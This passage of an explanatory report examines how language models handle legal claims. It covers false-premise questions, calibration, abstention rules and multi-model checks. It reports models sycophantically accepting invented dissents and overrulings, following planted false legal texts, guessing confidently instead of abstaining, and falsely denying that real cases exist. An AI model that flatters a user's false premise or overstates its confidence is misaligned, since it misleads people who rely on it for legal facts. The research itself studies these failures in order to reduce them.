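The CaseFacts prompts presented each claim neutrally and asked for a label, but people often put the claim inside the question. For example, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg voted with the majority in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States, so a question about what she argued in her dissent has a false premise. In 2023, ChatGPT produced a supposed dissent by her in that case.

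Dahl and colleagues tested this with two kinds of question. In the first, they named a real case and a real judge and asked about the judge's dissent, although the judge had not written one. They used 1,000 Supreme Court cases and 1,000 appeals court cases. In the second, they asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case that it had never overruled, again for 1,000 cases. A model made an error if it went along with the question. Any failure to supply the requested information counted as acceptable, including an abstention. These are the error rates, in percent:

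| Model | Invented dissent, Supreme Court | Invented dissent, appeals courts | Invented overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8 | 40.8 | 82.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

PaLM 2 accepted almost everything. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models on most other tasks, accepted more than two-thirds of the invented dissents and about half of the invented overrulings. GPT-3.5, by contrast, rejected the invented dissents more often than the invented overrulings. Part of the reason may be that it tended not to quote from opinions, as was also the case when the prompt contained no examples.

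The invented overrulings matter most to someone checking whether a case is still law. Real overrulings are rare, so most of the ones GPT-4 reported to such a user would be invented. Suppose a user asks in what year the Court overruled each of 1,000 cases, and it has overruled 10 of them. Even if GPT-4 gave a year for all 10, at its 53.1% rate it would also give one for about 526 of the other 990. Fewer than 2% of the years it gave would be for overruled cases.

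People who ask when a case was overruled may have read about the overruling, so the premise is more likely to be true than if they had picked a case at random. But Dahl and colleagues point out that people doing legal research are often unsure about the question as well as the answer, especially if they have no legal training. Someone who has misread a news report about *Engel v. Vitale* could ask when the Court overruled it, and a model that supplied a year would confirm the misunderstanding.

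### Why denying everything can look like resistance

Dahl and colleagues report that Llama 2 often rejected a question about an invented dissent by saying that the case or the judge did not exist, when both were real. They counted these answers as successes because the model had not accepted the false premise, so its apparently excellent results include false denials. They note that other tasks measure the tendency to deny real cases.

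Such an answer replaces a user's false belief with a worse one. If someone asks about Ginsburg's dissent in *Obergefell* and the model replies that there is no such case, the user may stop believing in the dissent but now wrongly believes that the case does not exist.

Questions with false premises therefore need to be paired with similar questions whose premises are true. A simple measure is the percentage of true premises that a model accepts minus the percentage of false ones it accepts. A model that accepts everything scores 0 (100 − 100), as does one that denies everything (0 − 0), so a model has to tell true premises from false ones to score well. Dahl and colleagues asked models whether real and invented Supreme Court cases existed, and the difference was about 80 points for GPT-4 and 34 for GPT-3.5. They didn't ask matching questions about real dissents, so we can't tell how much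 of Llama 2's or GPT-3.5's success came from knowledge.

The same problem affects Gemma's memory check. A model that answered "inconsistent" to all 10,471 claims would have been useless, but it would have had no false acceptances.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose a more detailed way to score answers. They distinguish six things a response can do, alone or in combination: answer, narrow the claim, ask for missing facts, warn, abstain, or correct a false premise. Under this scheme, a model that said *Obergefell* did not exist would get no credit for correcting the premise, because a proper correction would say that Ginsburg joined the majority.

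Their main example is a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The deadline is 60 days because a federal agency is a party, but a model could agree with the person and cite a real rule that sets 30 days for ordinary civil cases. The mistake is easy to miss because 30 days would be correct for most other people. A model that refused to discuss deadlines would avoid the error, but the person would still not know that they have 60 days.

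Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on 18 answers to six questions. They wrote the answers themselves, so the exercise shows how the scoring works but does not measure any model.

### How the wording of a question shifts the verdict

A user who wants to know whether *Engel* is still law could ask "Has the Supreme Court overruled *Engel*?", which allows either answer. "The Court overruled *Engel*, didn't it?" shows that the user expects a yes. "In what year did the Court overrule *Engel*?" can be answered directly only with a date, so the model has to reject the premise to be right.

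The last two versions might produce more false acceptances for at least two reasons. The first is that language models learn to predict text. When people ask in writing what year a court overruled a case, the court usually did overrule it, and the answer usually contains a year. A model that has learned this pattern will assign a higher probability to a year than to a correction, whatever it has stored about the case.

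The second reason is later training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn better ratings. Raters tend to like agreement, so this training can make models sycophantic, meaning they agree with a user even about things they would otherwise reject. Dahl and colleagues regard accepting false legal premises as a form of sycophancy.

Both mechanisms lead to agreement bias, a tendency to accept claims more often than the evidence justifies. In *Know Your Limits*, models add assumptions that have a similar effect without any pressure from the user. It is hard to tell from the verdict alone whether a model deferred to the user, followed a pattern in its training text or filled a gap with a guess.

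Dahl and colleagues' results are consistent with an effect of wording but don't isolate it. GPT-4 accepted none of the invented Supreme Court cases when the researchers asked whether each case existed, but it accepted most of the invented dissents when they asked about the dissent's content. The questions also concerned different facts, and who dissented in a case is harder to remember than whether the case exists. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, accepting invented cases more often than invented dissents. A clean experiment would ask both whether a judge dissented and what that same dissent said.

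Clearer evidence about wording comes from questions of interpretation. American judges sometimes have to decide what a word in a statute or contract means to ordinary people, and some have considered asking a language model. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompting from the bench* that slight changes to the format of such a question could lead models to very different conclusions. They warn that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this by choosing the wording. These questions do not require a model to remember any case, so wording can evidently change a model's legal verdict even when its memory is not at fault.

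### Newer tests of mistaken assumptions

The developer Peter Gostev created BullshitBench, a more recent test of false premises. According to Steel, which publishes a leaderboard of AI benchmarks, it has 100 prompts built on nonsense, 15 of them about law. The prompts use 13 techniques, such as referring to a plausible framework that does not exist. A model can clearly reject the nonsense, raise some doubts but go along with it, or accept it.

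Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reports results for more than 80 models from 16 providers. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than all the others. Arena takes this as a sign that particular training choices can make a model reliably challenge broken premises. If so, language models need not have acceptance rates as high as those of the 2023 models.

However, the results are only indirect evidence about case law. A model can often recognise nonsense by reasoning about the question, but it has to know something about a case to recognise an invented overruling. Fifteen legal prompts are also too few to compare models precisely. The three models that graded the answers, one of them a Claude model, agreed on the outcome only about 80% of the time. Because all 100 prompts are nonsense, a model that objected to every question would get a perfect score, much as Llama 2 nearly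 did.

People without lawyers may rely on popular misconceptions about the law, so they may be especially likely to ask questions with false premises. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites figures showing that 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one party without a lawyer. In state courts, the share is about three-quarters. Lou and Shin think a model will most likely accept the misconception and build its answer on it.

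They do not test this prediction. In their experiment, they added typing errors and irrelevant sentences to 100 law exam questions, which lowered the accuracy of three small OpenAI models to varying degrees. They also cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that when a prompt left out a detail, models silently filled it in 41.1% of the time. In Gemma's memory check, the missing detail was the name of the case, so Gemma may have silently chosen a case and judged the claim against it.

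A false premise can also come from a document. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how acts of European Union law affect one another, for example when one repeals another. They altered details in the relevant texts, such as dates or the scope of a rule, so that the texts pointed towards a wrong answer, and then gave the texts to models. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

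The models tended to follow the altered texts even when these conflicted with what they had learned in training, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that a model that is better at following instructions can be worse at resisting a false authority. Their questions concern European legislation and supply a text, so the results do not directly give error rates for checks from memory. But a model could also follow a mistaken summary of an American case that a user pastes in, perhaps from an opponent's brief.

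One possible remedy is to have the model list a question's assumptions and check each one before it answers. For "In what year did the Court overrule *Engel*?", the main assumption is that the Court overruled *Engel*. However, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports in its subtitle that weak checking of assumptions makes a model worse at answering questions in general.

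A model often lacks the knowledge to check assumptions about case law, so checking them before answering could lead it to reject many sound questions. GPT-4 answered that about a fifth of real Supreme Court cases did not exist, and it would have rejected many sound questions if it had first checked whether each case existed.

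## When a model should decline to judge, and whether it does

A model that can't tell whether a claim about a court case is true can abstain instead of accepting or rejecting it. The user can then look the case up. Looking it up takes some effort, so abstaining makes sense only when the model is unsure enough, and a wrong answer harmful enough, to justify that effort.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

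Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and an abstention scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the model's verdict is right, answering earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is more than the 0 for abstaining whenever

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good, *k* is 1, and the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With *k* = 5 the threshold is 83.3%, and with *k* = 10 it is 90.9%. Demir uses these three values as illustrations and knows of no measurement of *k* for legal research. *k* must vary widely, since a wrong verdict does much less harm to a curious newspaper reader than to a lawyer about to file a brief.

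Under plain accuracy, a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. This makes *k*, and therefore the threshold, zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for every test that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

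Suppose a model can correctly judge 60 of 100 true-or-false claims and can only guess at random on the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it gets about 80 of the 100 right and 20 wrong.

| Policy | Accuracy | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 5 | Score, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess when unsure | 80% | 60 | −20 | −120 |
| Abstain when unsure | 60% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Guessing scores 20 points higher on accuracy, but a fifth of the resulting verdicts are wrong and the user can't tell which. The two policies tie at *k* = 1 because a coin toss is right half the time.

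Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the test. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than *t* confident, and the model would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. This is the same rule solved for the penalty, so a threshold of 90% goes with a penalty of 9. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) A single model can be the best at every setting if the threshold is explicit; otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious the graders want the model to be.

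The rule treats all wrong verdicts alike, which doesn't suit case-law checks very well. A user wrongly told that a claim is false will often look the case up, but a user wrongly told that it is true may not. If the penalty is 10 for wrongly answering "true" and 1 for wrongly answering "false", the model should answer "true" only if the claim is more than 90.9% likely to be true, answer "false" if it is less than 50% likely, and abstain in between.

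### Four situations that call for abstention

A model should most clearly decline to judge a claim when it doesn't know the case. It can still estimate how likely the claim is from the court, year and subject, and for a true-or-false question that estimate may look accurate. If 19 of every 20 claims that users submit are true, a model that always answers "true" is right 95% of the time. That passes the threshold even at *k* = 10, but the user learns nothing about the claim. A checker should therefore abstain when its confidence comes only from how often claims are true in general, even if the scoring rule permits an answer.

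It is harder for a model to detect that it can recall a case's name but not its holding. The model should abstain if it can't recall anything that would distinguish the claim from the most similar false one.

A model should also abstain on recent decisions, since it can't know the holding of a case decided after its training cutoff. For an older case, it can judge what the court decided and abstain on whether the decision is still law.

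Finally, the claim may be ambiguous. A model could be 99% sure what *Engel v. Vitale* held and still be unable to judge "The Supreme Court banned school prayer", because it doesn't know whether the user means official prayers or all prayers. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory, in which they judge an answer from the prompt and response alone. They mention hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking a question as alternatives to "I don't know". When a claim is ambiguous, asking what the user means or giving a verdict for each meaning is more helpful than abstaining.

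### Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

The rule works only if the model's estimate of *p* is roughly right. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|.

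Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 60 of them, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It is 60% confident in the other 40, and 22 of those (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Even an error of 0.11 can make the rule fail. At *k* = 10, the model would answer the 60 claims on which its confidence is 95%, since that is above the threshold of 90.9%. It would earn 48 points and lose 120, for a total of −72, so it would have done better to abstain on every claim.

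Dahl and colleagues measured calibration in their four models from 2023. They took each model's answer at temperature zero, sampled ten more answers at temperature one, and used the share that agreed with the first answer as the model's confidence. Across the tasks with known answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident. Calibration was generally worse on harder tasks and for lower courts.

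GPT-4 made the fewest errors of the four models, but it was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, so its mistakes were harder to spot. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, it was wrong about 80% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.443, so it must often have repeated the same wrong name.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still get every answer wrong, so PaLM 2's good score is less impressive than it looks. Without examples in the prompt, it got practically every appeals court citation wrong, yet its ECE on that task was only 0.004. It invented a different citation almost every time, so its measured confidence was close to zero, which matched its accuracy. A useful model also has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

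Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers, may be part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after this stage. The model was well calibrated before it, and they point out that such training can move a model away from the objective that produces good calibration.

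### Removing the right holding from CaseHOLD

Demir's study, published in October 2026, tests whether much newer models abstain on questions about case law. It uses the 5,314 test questions of CaseHOLD, in which a model reads a passage from an opinion and picks the holding of a case cited there. Demir added a sixth option to every question, stating that none of the listed holdings was right. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions (31%), Demir replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

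In one of these questions, a court declines to introduce a remedy that looks fairer in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*, a 2000 appeals court decision. The replacement holding is about claims and remedies that someone failed to pursue in time. All six generative models picked it, while three of the four decision models correctly chose "none".

Decision models, which developers build on large language models, return a probability for each option. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026, and by October a community index listed more than 170. Chatbot training usually rewards answers that people like, whereas TypeSafe trains Jev to give probabilities that match how often each outcome occurs. In principle, these are the probabilities that the abstention rule needs.

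The table gives Demir's two error rates for each model, in percent. The last column, calculated from the published rates and accuracies, is the share of all 5,314 questions on which the model picked a wrong holding, whether or not the right one was available.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right one was there | Wrong holding, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
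| *Decision models* | | | |
| Jev | 30.1 | 26.2 | 18 |
| d1-ultra | 41.0 | 9.5 | 20 |
| pplx-decider | 56.5 | 1.8 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8 | 9.5 | 35 |
| *Generative models* | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8 | 4.2 | 19 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6 | 7.0 | 34 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1 | 7.7 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1 | 2.8 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1 | 2.6 | 42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6 | 2.1 | 48 |

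Five of the six generative models picked a holding on most questions where none was right. Jev picked one least often, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

Jev looks less cautious in the last column. Gemini picked a wrong holding on about as many questions overall as Jev did, because it made fewer mistakes when the right holding was among the options. It also abstained needlessly on only 4.2% of the answerable questions. Jev would do better than Gemini only if a wrong holding were considered more than roughly 25 times as bad as a needless abstention. Even that depends on a difference of about 30 questions, which could be due to chance.

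Jev is more cautious than pplx-decider but worse at telling when the right holding is missing. Demir measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model gives "none" a higher probability on a random question without the right holding than on a random question with it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Jev scored 0.784 and pplx-decider 0.887. The latter picked a holding far more often because it needs a lot of evidence before it chooses "none". A user can correct this by setting a lower threshold for abstaining, which is the main practical advantage of getting probabilities. With the threshold set to match Gemini's rate of needless abstention, pplx-decider would recognise 57.7% of the questions without a right holding, compared with Gemini's 62.2%, at about one-fiftieth of the price.

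Asking an ordinary model for its confidence works much less well. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna stated its confidence with each answer. It picked a holding in 60% of the questions where none was right, with an average confidence of 0.91, just above the threshold for *k* = 10. Its ECE was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

These results don't measure a check from memory, because the models had the passage and could see that none of the holdings fitted it. On the other hand, a model checking a single claim doesn't have five options from which to pick the closest. The wording of the question, "Which holding statement is the one the citing court gave for that case?", may also have encouraged picking, because it suggests that one of them is correct. Demir also tested only one kind of missing authority. A real search may find no usable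 authority because the case was never decided, comes from the wrong jurisdiction or is no longer law.

### Abstaining on statute questions from memory

The closest test of abstention from memory concerns statutes. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions about South Korean fire-safety law with GPT-4o's help. One asks how to measure the floor area of a building when checking whether its openings are large enough. The last option is that the given information is not enough to answer. In one condition, five models saw only the question and the options. These are the percentages of each kind of answer:

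| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6 | 18.5 | 14.9 |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1 | 30.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5 | 26.5 | 13.0 |
| Exaone 3.5-7.8B | 58.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 36.9 | 6.8 |

The models that abstained most made the fewest errors. HyperClovaX's plain accuracy is almost seven points higher than Exaone's, but it also gives more wrong answers. Exaone scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times the credit for a right one.

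None of the models abstained nearly often enough for high stakes. GPT-4o was right on 78% of the questions it answered, and the others were right on 60% to 70% of theirs. At *k* = 5, a model must get 83.3% of its answers right to break even, so every model would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

The abstention rates are hard to interpret. The prompt for this condition was an instruction to pick the most appropriate option, with no mention of abstaining. A model that took "the given information" literally could have chosen the last option every time, because the question was the only information it had. All five models are also older than most of those in Demir's study, and they had a one-in-four chance of guessing right.

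Demir cites *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers twenty datasets, for the finding that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining when they should. Training on law may have a similar effect. When Chae and colleagues gave two Qwen models further training on legal text, the models answered more questions correctly from memory. But they also became more likely to answer when a prompt contained only one of the two provisions they needed, even though the instructions were to choose "cannot determine" in that situation.

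### Labels, thresholds and announced rewards

The simplest remedy is to offer a "cannot tell" label. Without one, a model can abstain only by misusing another label, as the two-label prompt in CaseFacts required. But offering the label is not enough, since every model in Demir's study had one and most rarely used it.

Telling a model to use the label can have the opposite effect. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several prompts on PopQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, many about obscure subjects. One prompt just told the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. Another method had the model state its confidence and kept only the most confident answers. The paper's own prompt asks for a confidence figure, states the reward for each outcome and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table shows the percentage of questions each model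 answered, then the percentage of those answers that were wrong.

| Prompt | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97 / 53 | 100 / 44 | 96 / 68 |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 29 / 22 | 70 / 33 | 0.2 / 12 |
| Confidence threshold | 56 / 32 | 71 / 33 | 45 / 57 |
| I-CALM | 56 / 36 | 71 / 32 | 45 / 52 |

Given the same plain instruction, Gemini answered 70% of the questions and Llama answered almost none. A prompt that works well with one model can therefore make another useless, so developers would have to test it again whenever they changed models.

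To test whether the models abstained on the right questions, Zong and colleagues asked them for a best guess after every abstention. They added the share of wrong answers a model withheld to the share of right answers it kept, then subtracted 1, so random abstention scores 0. They report that I-CALM improved this score by 28.7% over the confidence threshold. That figure averages an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama, by far the weakest of the three models.

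The announced rewards also make it possible to check whether models follow the abstention rule. I-CALM offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If a wrong answer loses *k* points and abstaining earns *r*, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above (*k* + *r*)/(1 + *k*), which is 70% here. GPT-5 mini's answers under this prompt were right about 64% of the time on average, so it must have answered many questions where its chance was below 70%.

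The mismatch is obvious with more extreme rewards and penalties, which Zong and colleagues tested using what appears to be a version of the prompt without the added principles. When they raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but about 42% of its answers were wrong at either penalty. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the share of wrong answers to 28.5%. But a model that maximised its score would not have answered any questions, because abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned only 1. Announcing a reward evidently makes the model more cautious, but doesn't make it calculate when abstaining would score higher.

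Applying the threshold outside the model, by discarding every answer whose confidence is too low, is more reliable. In Demir's pilot, discarding GPT-6 Luna's answers with a stated confidence below 0.90 reduced its wrong picks to about the level that a decision model's veto achieved. However, finding the right threshold requires questions with known answers. A threshold based on well-known Supreme Court cases may be much too low for trial-court rulings, where models tend to be overconfident.

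Training can also change how often a model abstains. Before extra training, the open model Qwen3-8B abstained on 58.1% of the CaseHOLD questions that had a correct holding. Demir trained one copy to reproduce Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions, which took about 90 minutes on a single graphics card. That copy abstained on 24.6% of the questions with a correct holding, and its ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.025. When no holding was correct, it still picked one 31.2% of the time. A second copy, trained on the correct answers, abstained on only 7.2% of the questions with a correct holding, but it picked a holding in 38.1% of the questions without one. A law firm could run either copy on its own computers, without sending client documents to an outside company.

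### Repeated sampling and signals inside the model

Asking a model the same question several times exposes invented citations well, but it misses any mistake the model repeats. A model is more likely to repeat a mistake when there are few possible answers. GPT-3.5 was wrong about half the time when asked whether an appeals court had affirmed or reversed, but its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.557, so its repeated answers must mostly have agreed.

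A verdict on a claim is a choice between two or three labels, so ten matching verdicts are weak evidence. It would probably be better to ask the model to state the holding ten times, without showing it the claim, and compare the answers with each other and with the claim. This takes more work and would cause needless abstentions when a model can recognise a holding but not state it.

Developers with access to a model's internal activity can also use it to detect likely errors. In *Peeking Inside LLMs*, Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026) trained a small neural network as a detector, to predict from this activity whether a model's legal verdict was right. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B read Indian Supreme Court cases and predicted whether the court had accepted or rejected the appeal. It was right 54.8% of the time. Withholding every verdict the detector flagged raised accuracy to 84.5% on the rest,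 but left only 43.4% of the cases answered. The detector flagged 85% of the wrong verdicts and 34% of the right ones.

Because there were only two possible verdicts, Santra and colleagues also tried reversing flagged verdicts instead of withholding them. The system then answered every case and was right 74.9% of the time. Under the scoring rule, reversing is better than withholding only when *k* is below about 2. The models were small and were given the case text, and the method doesn't work for commercial models that users can reach only through a company's servers. Training the detector also requires thousands of cases with known outcomes.

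### Asking a second model

Demir's most practical result is the agreement gate, which accepts an answer only if two models choose the same option and otherwise sends the question to a person. Demir calculated its effect on 3,720 questions, after setting the rest aside to tune the methods that need a threshold. Gemini 3.8 Flash, used alone, picked a wrong holding in 18.4% of them. Requiring pplx-decider to agree lowered the rate to 9.4% and raised the cost by about 1%.

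The gate's main drawback is the human time it takes. The share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was there rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The gate caused about 108 needless reviews for every 100 wrong citations it prevented. That is worthwhile if a wrong citation is noticeably worse than having to look up a case.

The total workload is larger than 12.7%, because a person also has to deal with the questions where the right holding was missing, which Demir doesn't count as reviews. These make up about 31% of all questions. The gate missed at most 9.4 percentage points of them, so it correctly flagged at least 22% of all questions. Adding the needless reviews brings the total to more than a third.

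The gate would have worked better if the two models' mistakes had been unrelated. pplx-decider picked a wrong holding in about a quarter of the questions, but when Gemini was wrong, pplx-decider picked the same wrong holding about half the time. Two models checking a claim from memory could share even more errors, since both have probably learned from the same opinions and neither has a passage to read. If many websites repeat a mistaken account of a holding, the models may agree on it only because both learned it.

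Demir also tried letting the decision model reject an answer when it gave "none" a high enough probability. In another setup, the decision model answered first and called the generative model only when its own confidence was low. When a wrong citation counted as five times as bad as a needless review, some combination of the two models beat either model alone for every pair. When it counted as ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half the questions to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

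### Whether a checker that often abstains is useful

A checker that declines to answer more than half of its questions seems to defeat its purpose. A user who keeps getting "I cannot tell" may stop asking or switch to a model that always answers. Llama's 0.2% answer rate on PopQA is an extreme example, but a model that abstains on a quarter of the claims it could judge, as Jev did, also wastes a lot of its users' time.

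The rule can take this into account by deducting *c* points for an abstention, which lowers the threshold to (*k* − *c*)/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 10 and an abstention that loses as many points as a right verdict earns, the threshold is 81.8% instead of 90.9%. The objection is therefore a good reason to lower the threshold when looking cases up is slow or expensive, but not to remove it.

The usefulness of a model that often abstains also depends on what the user would do without it. Courts expect lawyers to read and verify every authority they cite, as Demir notes, so a lawyer still has to open the case even when the model correctly answers "true". For a lawyer, the checker is mainly useful for showing which citations to examine first, and "I cannot tell" does this almost as well as "false", provided the model abstains mostly on claims it would have got wrong. Someone who has no access to a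 legal database, or doesn't know how to use one, gets much less from an abstention but is also the least likely to notice a wrong verdict.

Abstentions would be less frustrating if they were more specific. If a model answers that it remembers the holding of *Engel* but can't tell whether a court has overruled it since its training ended, the user needs to check only the later history. If it answers that it doesn't recognise the case, the user first needs to find out whether the case exists.

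## What changes when the model is given the opinion or can search

When the prompt contains the court's opinion, the model has to find the relevant passage and judge whether that passage supports the claim, rather than remember the case. A model with a search tool has to find the right opinion first, and it may fail to find it.

### Judging a claim with the full opinion in the prompt

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) built a dataset, PARCEL, to test how well models judge a claim against an opinion. It has 3,396 claims about 85 decisions that the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, issued in 2024 and 2025. The claims imitate the notes that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation to explain what the case stands for.

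A language model wrote 849 true claims from the text of the decisions. A model then altered these to produce "refuted" claims, which the decision contradicts, and "not found" claims, which the decision neither supports nor contradicts. About half of the final claims are refuted, and each of the other labels covers a quarter.

Seven models judged every claim with the full decision in the prompt. Demir and Canbaz call this "closed-book", but they mean only that the model should use nothing except the decision. Their main measure of risk is the false entailment rate (FER), which is the rate of false acceptance:

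FER = P(answer is "supported" | correct label is "refuted" or "not found").

The table splits this rate by the correct label. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Refuted claims accepted | Not-found claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 94 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 9.1 | 11.7 |
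| GPT-OSS-120B | 90 | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 4.4 | 48.8 |

Together, the models accepted 4.3% of the refuted claims and 15.4% of the not-found claims. A model only has to find the contradicting passage to reject a refuted claim, but it has to check the whole opinion to conclude that something is missing.

Llama accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the average for not-found claims drops to 9.9%, while the average for refuted claims stays at 4.3%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the two rates are almost the same.

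Gemini 3 Flash may have been judging claims it wrote itself, though, which could have given it an advantage. Demir and Canbaz used it to collect the real parentheticals that served as examples, and they name no other model as the writer of the claims. They also don't report having lawyers check the labels.

Some alterations were much harder to detect than others:

| Alteration | Correct label | Average accuracy (%) |
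|---|---|---|
| Adding a precedent that the decision never cites | Not found | 72 |
| Adding an argument that the court supposedly declined to address | Not found | 80 |
| Adding a plausible detail, such as the trial judge's name | Not found | 81 |
| Attributing the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | Refuted | 86 |
| Swapping one name for another from the same decision | Refuted | 91 |
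| Reversing the outcome | Refuted | 96 |
| Changing a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 97 |

Llama recognised only 24% of the added precedents, which lowers the first figure in particular. The other six models averaged about 83% on added precedents, 84% on added arguments and 89% on added details.

The label for added arguments is also debatable. If a decision never mentions an argument, the court did not address it, so a model that accepts the claim is not clearly wrong.

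Confusing the majority with a dissent is a serious mistake in practice, and two of the models failed to catch it almost a quarter of the time even though they had been given the decision.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since at least one of the seven was right on all but eight claims. But a simple vote would not help much, because at least four of the seven were right on only 95.3% of the claims, slightly worse than Gemini 3 Flash on its own.

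### When memory fills a gap in the opinion

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. Some involved tiny changes, such as a swapped name, and in others the models had relied on prior legal knowledge.

In one of these cases, the court upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim said the case was an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. That is the offence in section 600(2)(a), but the decision gives only the section number, so the correct label in PARCEL is "not found". The models often answered "supported".

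Whether this is an error depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants to know what the case was about gets a true answer, and a lawyer could justify the description by citing the statute alongside the case. But the answer is wrong under PARCEL's strict grounding requirement, which counts a claim as supported only if the supplied text supports it.

The main reason for strict grounding is that users can't tell from a verdict of "supported" whether the support came from the opinion or from the model's memory. The models happened to remember section 600 correctly, but the verdict would have looked the same if they had confused it with another section.

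Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority behind it supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. On this view, the New York decision supports the description only when read together with the statute.

The danger is greater when the model supplies a holding from memory. A model given *Engel v. Vitale* to read might accept the claim that the case barred prayers before football games, by relying on its memory of the later decision that did. A checker could avoid this by judging separately whether the opinion supports the claim and whether the claim is true, citing a source for the second judgment.

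Molfetta and colleagues, however, found that models given altered European legislation tended to follow it even where it conflicted with their training. This is compatible with the New York result if models use memory mainly to fill gaps. The altered legislation pointed to a definite answer, while the New York decision left out the description of the offence and the models supplied it. The low acceptance rate for refuted claims in PARCEL also fits this explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

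### Finding bad citations with search tools

A user who has only a citation needs a checker that can find the opinion. Liu and colleagues tested this with LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are the model-written holdings they had checked by hand. The set covers all five of their citation error types. For example, an excerpt might give the name *Boone v. Vinson* for the page where *Cinel v. Connick* begins, or cite page 511 instead of 514. In the altered quotations, synonyms replace one or two words.

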